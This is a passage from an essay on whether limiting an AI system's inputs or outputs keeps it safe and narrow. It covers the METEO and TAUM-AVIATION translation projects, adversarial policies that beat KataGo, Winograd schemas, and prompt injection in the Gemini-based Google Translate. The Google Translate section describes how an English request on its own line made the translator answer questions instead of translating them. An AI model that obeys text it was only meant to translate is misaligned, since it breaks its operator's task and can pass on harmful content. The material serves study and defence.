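Writers on the subject often make the contrast between METEO and TAUM-AVIATION look sharper than it was. Arnold (1990), in *Text typology and machine translation*, compares METEO's dictionary of fewer than 1,000 words with a figure of 40,000 for the aviation manuals. But the 40,000 was Lehrberger's estimate of all the words that such manuals might contain, and his sample had only 4,876. TAUM-AVIATION's dictionary had 4,054 entries, of which only 3,280 had a French equivalent. METEO's dictionary listed inflected forms separately, which may be why some counts put it below 1,000 words. The two dictionaries therefore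 differed by a factor of perhaps four. It is more telling that, after five years of work, TAUM-AVIATION's dictionary held about a tenth of the words its builders thought the system might encounter.

The failure rates aren't quite comparable either. METEO mostly rejected mistyped sentences, while many of TAUM-AVIATION's failures came from gaps and mistakes in its dictionary, in sentences a mechanic would have read without trouble.

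### Other reasons why one project succeeded

The comparison is close to a controlled experiment because the same group used the same general method to produce French sentences from two kinds of input. But the projects also differed in other ways. The aviation project lost its director early, had to coordinate teams in Montreal and Ottawa, and spent time developing new programming languages. Its sponsor wanted results in time for the delivery of a particular aircraft. Isabelle and Bourbeau report that in two later tests more than 70% of the failures had a known solution, and that twelve person-months of work would have corrected the vast majority of those. If they are right, the system had not reached the limit of what its method could do.

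The project ended for economic reasons. To cover the cost of an eight-person operating team, TAUM-AVIATION needed five to six million words a year, and the Translation Bureau did not have that much hydraulics text to translate. Other subjects could supply more text, so the group tested the system on a 5,800-word sample from electronics manuals. The grammar worked well, but the facts about which objects go with which verbs worked so poorly outside hydraulics that they did more harm than good. TAUM's funding ran out, and the group disbanded in September 1981.

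Weather forecasts were numerous and extraordinarily repetitive. In *From the Real World to Real Words*, Langlais, Leplus and colleagues collected more than four million sentences from Canadian forecasts of 2002 and 2003. When they treated days, months and telephone numbers as interchangeable, 87% of the sentences in a separate set had already appeared in the main collection. A program that only reused stored translations did quite well. This repetition may therefore have contributed as much to METEO's success as its grammar did.

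METEO's reputation for needing no revision also needs qualifying. Translators originally could not correct a sentence that METEO had accepted, and Thouin listed the ability to do so among the improvements he most wanted. By 1985 revised versions existed, and Macklovitch compared them with the machine's output for 1,257 sentences. Langlais and colleagues report that 11% of the sentences differed, even after he excluded errors caused by typing mistakes or omissions in the English. That is a good, though imperfect, result for weather reports that people wrote without restrictions on their language.

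The two projects still support the claim that open input is expensive to handle well, whatever form the output takes, but they are not evidence that handling it well makes a system hard to control. TAUM-AVIATION was less useful than METEO but about as easy to control.

### Bulletins outside the sublanguage

Restricting the subject does not fully restrict the input, because people still write things the grammar doesn't cover. Arnold calls sublanguages permeable. A report on a drug trial may use a small technical vocabulary for pages, then use unpredictable words to describe an everyday event that affected one of the patients.

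Even weather forecasts vary more than their subject would suggest. When the United States needed French forecasts for the 1996 Olympic Games in Atlanta, METEO's language model could not simply be transferred, because the American style differed so much from the Canadian. In *"Specialized" Machine Translation*, Chandioux and Grimaila (1996) describe the separate system they built, which they had to keep revising, supplying nine versions of its language model over the Games. One forecaster started writing "tommorrow", and within a few days "Georgia Horse Park" had become "Horse Park" and then "GHP". They put the system's accuracy at 93.2%.

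The more serious gap concerned warnings of dangerous weather, like the one from Winnipeg. Around 2005, people were still translating Canada's weather warnings by hand because METEO could not handle them. *Designing a machine translation system for Canadian weather warnings* (Gotti, Langlais and Lapalme, 2013) describes a different system for this purpose, which learned from existing translations and benefited from sources outside the subject. Part of the remedy was therefore broader knowledge. Still, METEO had failed in the safest available way, by leaving the warnings to human translators.

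METEO could not do that when a strange sentence fit its grammar. Chandioux reports that a forecaster once typed "outlook for tomorrow: little chance", and METEO produced *aperçu pour demain: faible possibilité* ("slight possibility"), with no indication of what was possible. In 1960, Bar-Hillel worried about a more dangerous version of this problem. If a chemistry glossary gives a Russian word its usual technical meaning in a passage that uses it differently, the translation can make sense but be wrong, and the reviser may have no reason to suspect an error.

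### When input works like a program

The Canadian forecasters did not want to send METEO misleading input. Around 2011, security researchers including Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and Sergey Bratus began to develop language-theoretic security, a general account of what happens when a sender does want to mislead. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2013) sets it out at length.

The valid inputs to any program form a language, in the mathematical sense of a set of strings. Part of the program has to recognise that language, whether or not its developers wrote down a grammar. Input also affects which instructions the program executes next. If the program starts acting on input before it has checked that all of it is valid, a carefully built message can make it carry out a sequence of steps that nobody designed. Composing such a message is much like writing a program, with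 the victim's software as the computer that runs it. Bratus and others call this accidental computer a "weird machine".

How well a developer can prevent this depends on how complicated the input language is. Computer scientists distinguish several levels:

- A regular language, such as dates in the form 05/12/2026, needs only a fixed amount of memory to recognise. An algorithm can also determine whether two recognisers accept exactly the same strings.
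- A deterministic context-free language allows nesting, as in correctly matched brackets, and a recogniser needs a stack to keep track of what is still open. An algorithm can still determine whether two recognisers agree.
- For context-free languages in general, a program can check any given string, but no algorithm can determine in every case whether two grammars describe the same language.
- If inputs can express arbitrary computation, no algorithm can predict in every case what an input will make the program do. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that the halting problem is unsolvable.

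Agreement between recognisers matters because different programs often read the same message. Certificate authorities, for example, vouch for the identity of websites. In 2010 Dan Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman showed that an authority's software could read one name in a certificate request while a web browser read another. An attacker could therefore obtain a certificate for his own site and use it to impersonate another.

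As a remedy, they propose using the simplest input language that will do the job, writing down its grammar, and checking the entire input before the rest of the program uses any of it. METEO roughly followed the last rule, since it analysed each sentence in full before translating any of it. Its parser probably would not have met the first, because Chandioux specified it as 300 context-sensitive rules, a more powerful kind of grammar than they recommend.

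The advice is harder to follow for a language model that reads arbitrary text. In the case of the program that scores candidates' CVs, a grammar can require a CV to be a text file of under 10,000 characters, but no known grammar admits every honest CV and excludes every CV containing a sentence meant to influence the model. The employer could replace the CV with a form that asks for dates, qualifications from a list and years of experience. That would make the input checkable, but it would remove most of the reasons for using a language model. Willison's design puts such a form between its two models, but the quarantined model still has to read whatever the stranger sent.

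The analogy can be taken too far. Classic weird machines arise from faults in ordinary software, and an attacker who exploits them may be able to run any code he chooses on the victim's computer. Hostile text in a CV acts on a model's predictions, and if ordinary code accepts only a score from the model, the text can change only that score. The theory gives a good reason to distrust open input, but the damage it can do still depends on what the program does with the model's answer.

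### Legal moves that defeat superhuman Go programs

If restricting inputs were enough to make a system reliable, Go programs should be very reliable. KataGo, a freely available program that plays far better than any human, has narrow inputs and outputs, and an opponent can send it only Go moves.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's neural network to predict its replies. Their first attack got KataGo to pass too early under a strict scoring rule for computer play, and some Go players dismissed it as a technicality. Their later attack was harder to dismiss and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

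The attacker won by exploiting an error in KataGo's play rather than by playing Go well. It set up a small group of stones for KataGo to surround, then gradually surrounded the resulting ring of KataGo's stones from outside. A competent human can see that such a ring is in danger, but KataGo tended to treat it as safe until it was too late to save, and then lost the entire group. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of Wang's co-authors, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play. The attack also beat other superhuman Go programs that it had not trained against, although much less often.

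Tom Tseng, Pelrine, Gleave and colleagues tested whether the weakness could be repaired in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). They tried three defences, and trained new attackers against each:

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added examples of the ring attack to its training | 91% |
| The researchers alternated many rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
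| The researchers replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the attacks they had been trained on, but new attackers found ways round all of them. Most of the reliable new attacks were further variations on the ring. This is discouraging because Go is close to an ideal setting for a defence. The rules are exact, the developers can generate as many games as their computing power allows, and self-play already trains the program against an opponent that is trying to beat it.

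These results are a problem for the view that a task is only as narrow as its inputs. Go has no ambiguous words, hidden instructions or unforeseen subjects, and KataGo receives every position exactly as the rules define it. Its errors come in predicting which groups of stones will survive, where it relies on a learned estimate instead of the rules. Its training could cover only a tiny fraction of the legal positions, and Wang's attacker found a set of positions where the estimate was badly wrong. Bar-Hillel's argument is about knowledge that a text leaves out, but a Go position leaves out very little. A restricted input can therefore still be hard, and an opponent who can choose among legal inputs can look for the hardest ones.

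The restriction did limit how KataGo could fail. Whatever moves Wang's program played, KataGo could only reply with a legal move or a pass, and the worst result was a lost game. No arrangement of stones could redirect it to another task, because it had learned no other. By contrast, the recruiter's program that produced a flan recipe relied on a model that had also learned about cooking. The rules of Go determine who has won, so KataGo's failures were also easy to recognise and gave its developers clear examples to train on.

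This is comforting largely because a move in Go has few consequences outside the game. A controller for a chemical plant might likewise accept only numbers within fixed ranges and return only one of ten valve settings. If it had a blind spot like KataGo's, someone who could influence the sensor readings might cause an explosion without sending an invalid number.

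## How much understanding a short answer about open input requires

It is easy to prove that some short answers are extremely hard to work out, so a system with a small output may still need to know a lot. It is harder to say how much understanding a particular task requires, because a system can often reach the right answer without the knowledge a person would use.

### Hard questions with one-bit answers

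A yes-or-no task on inputs of *n* bits is a rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to each of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible inputs. The answer for each input is independent of the others, so there are 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> such rules. Three bits allow 8 inputs and 256 rules. Ten bits allow 1,024 inputs and 2<sup>1,024</sup> rules, a number with 309 digits.

Most of these rules have no short description, because there are fewer than 2<sup>*m*</sup> programs shorter than *m* bits, and each program computes at most one rule. Fewer than one rule in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than a complete list of its answers. For typical 280-character messages, that list would have about 2 × 10<sup>84</sup> entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

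Real tasks aren't random rules, so the count proves only that a small output doesn't limit how hard a task can be. Two problems show that rules people care about can be hard too. In the satisfiability problem, the input is a list of logical conditions on true-or-false variables, and the answer is whether any assignment of values meets them all. No known method finds the answer quickly for every list. In the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable, the input is a program and the answer is just whether it will ever finish.

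However, an explicit rule determines what counts as a list of conditions or a program, and solving these problems takes no knowledge of customs offices or playpens. They are hard in much the same way as Go. They show that a one-bit task can be hard, but not that a one-bit answer about an email takes general understanding.

### Yes-or-no answers add up

A small output also restricts a system less when a caller can ask many questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one item out of 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, if each question halves the remaining items.

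Satisfiability gives a neat example. Suppose a host is deciding which of Ann, Bob and Carol to invite. She wants Ann or Bob to be there, but Ann refuses to come with Carol and also refuses to come without her. The host has a program that can only say whether some guest list meets a set of conditions. She can still get a complete guest list out of it:

1. Does any guest list meet all the conditions? Yes.
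2. Does any that includes Ann? No, so she leaves Ann out.
3. Does any that includes Bob but not Ann? Yes, so she invites Bob.
4. Does any that includes Bob and Carol but not Ann? Yes, so she invites Carol.

With *n* possible guests, a few extra lines of code produce a valid guest list, whenever one exists, from *n* + 1 calls to the program, even though each call returns only one bit.

The same method works on text if the caller can choose the questions. A 100-word summary carries about 550 bits, so in principle about 550 well-chosen yes-or-no answers could specify one. Typed decision models accept a new question with every request, so although each call is narrow, a program that makes many calls can use such a model for almost anything within the model's understanding. A spam filter's question is fixed, so the caller can vary only the email.

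In practice, errors accumulate. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, had two copies of the same language model play a guessing game. One copy saw between 4 and 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and had to identify a secretly chosen one. The other saw only the chosen paragraph and answered yes or no. The questioner had exactly as many questions as perfect halving would require, so ten for 1,024 paragraphs. Potash ran 408 games with six models. For the best five, the results fitted a simple formula in which each round succeeded with probability 0.928, independently of the rest:

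chance of winning = 0.928<sup>log<sub>2</sub> *N*</sup>

Here *N* is the number of paragraphs. A reliability of 93% per round gives a 47% chance of winning after ten rounds, and would give 22% after twenty. About half the losses came from wrong answers, and most of the rest came from questions that did not distinguish the chosen paragraph from the other candidates.

In an early version of the game, Potash told the answering model to rely on the document alone, and it said "yes" to only 21% of questions when about half should have got that answer. One document described a Spanish media group without mentioning that Spain is in Europe, so a model that followed the instruction had to say "no" when asked about Europe. Potash then rewrote the instruction to allow ordinary knowledge of the world. The output was always a single word, but the right word often depended on facts that weren't in the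 input, as Bar-Hillel had said of the toy box.

### Why AI-completeness is not a theorem

People who think such facts have no natural limit sometimes say that fully understanding open text is AI-complete, meaning as hard as building general human-level intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete" from the theory of computation. It was in use by 1987, when Erik Mueller called daydreaming another AI-complete problem in his doctoral thesis.

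The analogy with NP-completeness is loose. NP is an exactly defined class of problems, roughly those for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast program can convert every other problem in the class into it. Satisfiability provably has this property. Roman Yampolskiy has suggested a parallel definition, under which a problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and a fast program can convert any other AI problem into it. But "AI problem" has no formal definition, so nobody can prove that every AI problem converts into, say, translation.

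An informal version of the conversion is fairly convincing, though. Someone can turn almost any factual question into an email whose honesty depends on the answer. An email selling shares in a new kind of battery is probably a fraud if the battery could not work as described. A fraud filter that never made a mistake would therefore need to judge battery chemistry well, and other emails would require knowledge of maritime law or racehorse prices.

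The weakness of this argument is the word "never". No firm needs a perfect filter, and people sort their own mail fairly well without knowing much about batteries. The history of machine translation also shows that a system can be useful on ordinary text long before it can handle every text. AI-completeness concerns doing a task fully, so we can infer little from it about how much understanding a system needs to be right 99% of the time.

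### Winograd schemas

Researchers once hoped to test for understanding with questions that have only two possible answers. In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, named after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. One question asks who "they" refers to in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The answer is the councilmen, but it changes to the demonstrators if "advocated" replaces "feared". To answer correctly, a reader seems to need some idea of what councils and demonstrators want.

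*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes each schema as a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, a change that reverses the right answer. Both sentences must read naturally, and the answer shouldn't be obvious from simple word association or a rule such as "pills can't be pregnant". The tester picks one sentence of each pair at random. Any cue that gives the same answer for both sentences must be wrong for one of them, so a program that always chooses the nearest noun will be right half the time.

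Progress was slow and then very fast. Six systems entered a competition in 2016, and the best scored 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun problems. In May 2019 a language model with extra training on similar problems scored 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences. By November another model had reached 90.1%, compared with about 95% for people.

Several of the people who wrote about this defeat had helped create the challenge, and they concluded that they had been wrong to assume that resolving such pronouns required common sense. Some of the questions were flawed because word association was enough to answer them, as when a tree falls through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. But only 37 of the 273 sentences had this flaw, and a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so they can't explain a score of 90%. Kocijan and colleagues also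 cite work by Elazar and others, who attributed the high scores to lenient scoring, remaining flaws in the questions, and knowledge leaked from the training data. When they corrected for these, the scores fell significantly.

WinoGrande, a larger set of about 44,000 problems written by crowd workers, was meant to be harder to game. People score 94% on it. According to *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025), it too proved less challenging for language models than its makers had expected.

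Success on these puzzles did not guarantee success on ordinary pronouns. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, compared language models of up to 70 billion parameters with a smaller system trained to track who or what each expression refers to. They used five sets of Winograd-style puzzles and six sets of pronouns from sources such as news, conversations and novels. The language models did better than the smaller system on the puzzles but worse on some of the ordinary pronouns, which people had assumed were easier. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, also found that language models did well on standard tests but often failed after slight changes that would not be expected to trouble a person.

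The models in these studies are old, and today's are far more capable, but the problem with the evidence remains. Kocijan and colleagues had inferred how a machine must solve a problem from how people solve it, and a correct choice between two options could not show whether that inference was right.

### Right answers from surface cues

If a program can resolve pronouns without common sense, perhaps it can also filter spam, score CVs or route mail without general understanding. Systems often learn to rely on features that happen to accompany the right answer in their training examples, which researchers call shortcut learning. Someone who believes that a bounded output keeps a task narrow can regard this as good news, because a filter that relies on suspicious links and telltale phrases may be cheap to run, fast and quite hard to manipulate with persuasive text.

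A cue that usually points to the right answer can sometimes point to the wrong one. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built a test called HANS for programs that judge whether one sentence implies another. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the words "the actor danced" in a row, but does not imply that the actor danced. Models that did well on the usual test did very poorly on sentences like this. They had learned that a sentence generally implies any statement made up of its own words, which was true often enough in the examples they had seen.

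A more recent example is a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash his car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should he walk or drive? Most language models said he should walk, although the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that the answer "drive" is ambiguous evidence too. A model may give it because it has noticed that the car must get to the car wash, or because it tends to prefer driving. A tester can tell these apart by asking about someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for whom walking is the better choice.

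Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of this kind. In each pair a small edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp", reversed the choice that human raters preferred. If *p*<sub>A</sub> is how often a model chooses the cautious option when the hidden constraint applies, and *p*<sub>R</sub> is how often it does so after the edit has removed the constraint, its selectivity is

*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

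A model that always answers "drive" gets full marks on the ordinary test but has a selectivity of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the constraint applied, but it also chose the cautious option in 18% of trials where the constraint did not apply, so it ranked fourth of ten. The ten models' selectivity ranged from 0.41 to 0.88. Human raters scored 0.87, which is slightly inflated because their ratings were also used to select the questions. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher.

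The models take some account of the constraint, since they could not score as high as 0.88 using only the obvious cue. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven models leaned towards each answer. Mentioning the car wash instead of a coffee shop moved every model towards driving, but distance still affected the answer when it should not have. Six of the seven preferred walking to the car wash at short distances. The other, GPT-OSS-120B, was right at every distance, mainly because it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

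They also came across a failure in a system that returned only "correct" or "incorrect". They had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. It made no mistakes when its instructions contained just the question, the right answer and the answer to grade. When the instructions also described the hidden constraint, it marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers to questions from which the constraint had been removed. The instructions still included the right answer, but the added description was true only of the other question in each pair.

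### What a filter's average hides

Surface cues can be good enough for most of a system's inputs and useless for the rest. Suppose 99% of the messages that reach a filter are routine, and it judges 99.95% of them correctly. The other 1% need context, such as whether a firm really does owe a supplier money, and on these it is right 60% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. Its overall accuracy is

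0.99 × 0.9995 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.9955

or 99.55%. Most people would be pleased with that, and would have little reason to suspect that the filter understood almost nothing about the difficult messages. In a million messages it makes about 4,500 mistakes. Some 4,000 of them are among the 10,000 that need context.

Now suppose the firm wants 99.9%. Better handling of routine messages can't achieve this, because even a filter that never erred on them would only reach 99.6%. If routine performance stays the same, the accuracy *h* on the difficult messages has to satisfy

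0.99 × 0.9995 + 0.01*h* = 0.999

which gives *h* = 0.9495, or about 95%. An improvement of barely a third of a percentage point in the average therefore requires a filter that usually understands the messages it used to guess at.

The mix of messages can also change, and somebody who wants to get past the filter will try to change the mix. The table shows how the original filter and an improved one perform as the difficult messages become more common.

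| Messages that need context | Filter that gets 60% of them right | Filter that gets 95% of them right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.55% | 99.90% |
| 5% | 97.95% | 99.70% |
| 20% | 91.96% | 98.96% |
| 100% | 60% | 95% |

The bottom row applies to an opponent who sends only difficult messages. He can get four in ten of them mislabeled just by writing the kind of message the filter already handled badly, without hijacking it or giving it instructions. The 99.55% that the firm measured on its ordinary mail doesn't apply to his messages.

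I made these numbers up to fit the argument, of course, and a real filter will have different ones.

It is common, though, for a system to do very well on average and much worse on a small set of inputs that somebody can find.

### Elementary questions that models miss

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured a gap of this sort in language models. They collected 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, so a model that gets one right by luck or habit has a good chance of missing another.

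On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Some of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four unrelated questions all right only 89% of the time. The models also had the needed ability, in that the best five could always succeed at least once on a family. They were not reliable, which is a different shortcoming from the filter's lack of context, but a firm that acts on every answer suffers from both.

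The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, so the scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions. They are closer to what an opponent would find by trying easy-looking questions on older models and keeping the ones those models got wrong. Even so, the best models did well. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did with text and symbols.

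### Driverless cars on freeways

Driving, another task with a narrow output and an open input, depends heavily on visual perception. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has an excellent average record. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports that, by the company's figures, its cars have 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers do.

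The same cars sometimes misread situations that most drivers would find obvious. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* describes two cases near San Francisco. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction area closed to vehicles. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing the traffic. Even someone who had never seen police do this would probably guess that they didn't want to be overtaken. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said that automated vehicles make sophisticated judgements about the road but often "can't understand context".

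Crash figures are an imperfect measure of understanding, partly because a car can completely misjudge a road closure without harming anyone. Nobody was hurt in the construction area and no car hit anything, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles considered Waymo's cars an imminent hazard to road workers and barred them from the state's freeways from 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in the other states where it offered them.

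Waymo had already tried to improve its cars' judgement before the November incidents. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company paused freeway rides after similar incidents in the spring and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" when Waymo first opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

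The withdrawal narrowed the task's inputs. The cars can still steer, accelerate and brake as before, but passengers can no longer take them onto roads where a misunderstanding at high speed could kill someone. This resembles the practice of leaving weather warnings to human translators instead of METEO, but Waymo's restriction is much weaker because city streets also have roadworks and police officers, so many difficult inputs remain.

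Waymo's record fits neither view well. A system can evidently drive more safely than people while misunderstanding things that people understand, so open input does not always require human-like understanding. But the regulator still found the remaining mistakes unacceptable, even though the system's output was narrow, and restricting the steering angles further would not have helped.

### Finding out for a particular task

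How much understanding a task requires depends on how accurate the system has to be and on who chooses its inputs. A firm can specify both, then look for the inputs on which surface cues fail and measure accuracy on those separately.

A random sample is a poor way to do this because it contains few difficult messages. Among 1,000 messages to the filter described above, only about ten would need context. The weaker filter would make four or five mistakes in the whole sample and the improved one about one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Estimating an accuracy of 95% on the difficult messages to within two percentage points takes roughly 450 of them, or about 45,000 messages drawn at random. Collecting difficult messages on purpose and paying people to write more of them is cheaper.

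Pairs of test cases that differ in only one fact are especially useful. For example, the same email asking a firm to pay an invoice could appear once with a record showing that the firm ordered the goods and once with a record showing that it did not. A filter that relies on the email's style will give the same answer both times, even if its average accuracy is high.

The firm can also test a deliberately limited system on the same messages, such as one that receives only the sender's address, the links and the word count. If this system reaches the required accuracy on difficult messages, including new ones from people trying to beat it, that level of accuracy does not require general understanding on this task. METEO provided much the same kind of proof for weather bulletins.

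Failure is harder to interpret. If every system without broad knowledge fails at a task and models with it succeed, that is good evidence that the task needs such knowledge, but someone may still find a shortcut. The designers of the Winograd challenge chose their sentences with great care and were confident that no such shortcut existed.

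## Whether a translator or summariser can understand a text without obeying it

Many of the texts people want translated are full of instructions. The aircraft manuals that TAUM-AVIATION translated contained little else, but the program could not act on an instruction to drain a hydraulic reservoir, because all it could do with a sentence was translate it into French. Human interpreters understand far more than the program did, and they also translate instructions without obeying them. If a witness says "Close the window, please," the interpreter repeats the request in French and does not close the window.

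To translate a request well, a system has to represent what is being requested, but representing a request is different from carrying it out. Similarly, a summariser should report that an email's sender wants payment by Friday without making the payment. The bounded-output view depends on systems keeping to this distinction in practice, because requiring the output to be a translation or summary rules out very little. Someone who judges a task by its inputs can accept the distinction and still argue that whoever writes the text can get present language models to carry out a request they were only meant to translate or summarise.

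A language model can carry out many requests just by writing. If its job is to translate "What is the capital of France?" into French, it may return the French question or "Paris". Both are strings, so the program that receives the output can't easily tell whether the model translated the question or answered it.

### What joins the two acts

Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023), in *Jatmo*, attribute prompt injection to the missing boundary between instructions and other text in language models, and to instruction tuning, a stage of fine-tuning in which developers train a model on requests paired with good responses. A base model, which has only been pre-trained, continues whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning makes it fulfil requests, and it may then fulfil an outsider's requests too. Developers can label the outsider's text as data, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt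 Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from its label.

If this diagnosis is right, obedience comes from how models are built and trained, and developers should be able to reduce it without reducing understanding.

### Google Translate in February 2026

In December 2025, Google began using Gemini, its family of general language models, for text in Google Translate. Yao (2025), in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, promised a better grasp of nuance. About two months later, the Tumblr user Argumate posted screenshots of the service answering questions as well as translating them. Argumate had typed a question in Chinese and, on the next line, an English request to answer it. Google Translate returned the question in English, followed by an answer in brackets.

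A LessWrong post, *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning*, describes a replication of Argumate's tests in a desktop browser on 7 February 2026. The results matched Argumate's on every test but one, in which Google Translate refused to give an opinion about Google's founders. When asked whether it thought it was conscious, it answered about half the time. It also gave the sum of 2 and 2, named the capital of France and described what happened in Beijing in 1989.

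The effect appeared in translations from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French into English, but not from English into other languages. The request had to be in English and on its own line, and rewording it usually made the service translate normally.

Other people who tried the experiments had mixed results. On 10 February, one reader could not reproduce any of them and just got the English line back. Another succeeded only with automatic language detection switched on. A third got an answer in a desktop browser, but not when the browser identified itself as a phone. Google probably served different translators to different users. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reports that the behaviour appeared in the service's new Advanced mode and that switching to Classic mode avoided it.

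Google has not said exactly which model was running. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reports that the service's output identified it as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but this is not reliable evidence. In the replies to the LessWrong post, its output also said that it was a teacher, was wearing trousers and had hair, with the colour left as a blank to fill in. These look like sample answers to a question rather than reports about the system, and the output saying it is conscious deserves no more weight. It is also unclear how much Google had trained the model specifically to translate.

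The post's author suggested that the model could not tell text to translate from text to obey, because it had to understand the text to translate it. The replication counts against this explanation. The service translated French, German and Japanese versions of the request normally, so it must have represented them fairly well, but it did not carry them out. It also sometimes answered and sometimes translated the same text. Unless Google switched models between attempts, the model presumably understood that text about equally well each time and varied only in whether it obeyed.

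### Which part of Drexler's claim it touches

It is awkward for this to happen in Google Translate, because the contents list of Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute gives translation as the example of "a safe, potentially superintelligent service". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) also explained his idea with a future version of Google Translate.

The episode does not affect most of Drexler's argument. Nobody found that the service had goals, pursued a plan or did anything beyond returning a string, and each job still ended with its answer. But the assumption that the string would be a translation was wrong. The Decoder reports that a well-known tester of AI safeguards used the same trick to get instructions for making drugs and malware, which no translation of the input would have contained.

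The episode is a good test of the design that replaced Drexler's original one, in which a company gives a general model one job. It isn't a fair test of the translator he described in 2019, because Gemini, unlike that translator, is a general model. Drexler's 2023 description of general models used for one job as "flawed, but bounded" is accurate only if "bounded" refers to the length of the job and the lack of tools.

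### Earlier tests on translation

Researchers had seen translators do this before. In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) translated 817 English questions into German, French, Romanian and Russian using mBART-50, a model fine-tuned only for translation, which they noted had no tendency to answer questions. They then asked six families of language models to translate the questions, once unchanged and once with an added sentence telling the model to answer instead.

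The results were hard to score with a standard measure of translation quality, which compares the words of the output with those of a reference translation. In one case, an answer to the question scored 39 and a good translation scored 23, because the answer repeated more of the expected words. Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore counted how many outputs ended in a question mark. The table gives the average over all models for two languages.

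| Direction | Plain questions | Questions with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| German into English | 90.4% | 62.9% |
| English into German | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| French into English | 92.6% | 73.4% |
| English into French | 73.9% | 54.5% |

In the left-hand column, about a quarter of the outputs from English sources failed to end in a question mark, although nobody had tried to interfere. Sun and Miceli-Barone found that models often answered these questions, probably because a question in the language a model knows best is the strongest distraction. The two directions don't cover quite the same models, since two of the families translated only out of English. But the gap between directions was just as wide for Russian, on which neither family was tested.

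Larger models sometimes did worse. With the added sentence, the GPT-3 and InstructGPT models got better at translating from English into German and French up to the second or third of four sizes, then dropped sharply at the largest. Two later models of that largest size reversed the drop. The larger Llama 2 models also did worse at translating into English, but including one example translation in the prompt largely fixed this. One possible explanation is that models first become able to notice a stray instruction and learn to disregard it only with further training. All of these models are now old, and checking for a question mark is a crude test. Some models, for example, passed by repeating the English question without translating it.

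### Training a model that never learned to follow instructions

Piet and colleagues tried to produce something closer to Drexler's translator, starting from a base model. Their method, Jatmo, has three steps:

1. Collect harmless inputs for one task, such as English passages to translate into French.
2. Have an instruction-tuned model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, do the task on each of them.
3. Fine-tune a base model on the resulting pairs of inputs and outputs.

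The finished model receives only the passage, with no instruction, because the task is built into its weights. It has never been trained to follow requests.

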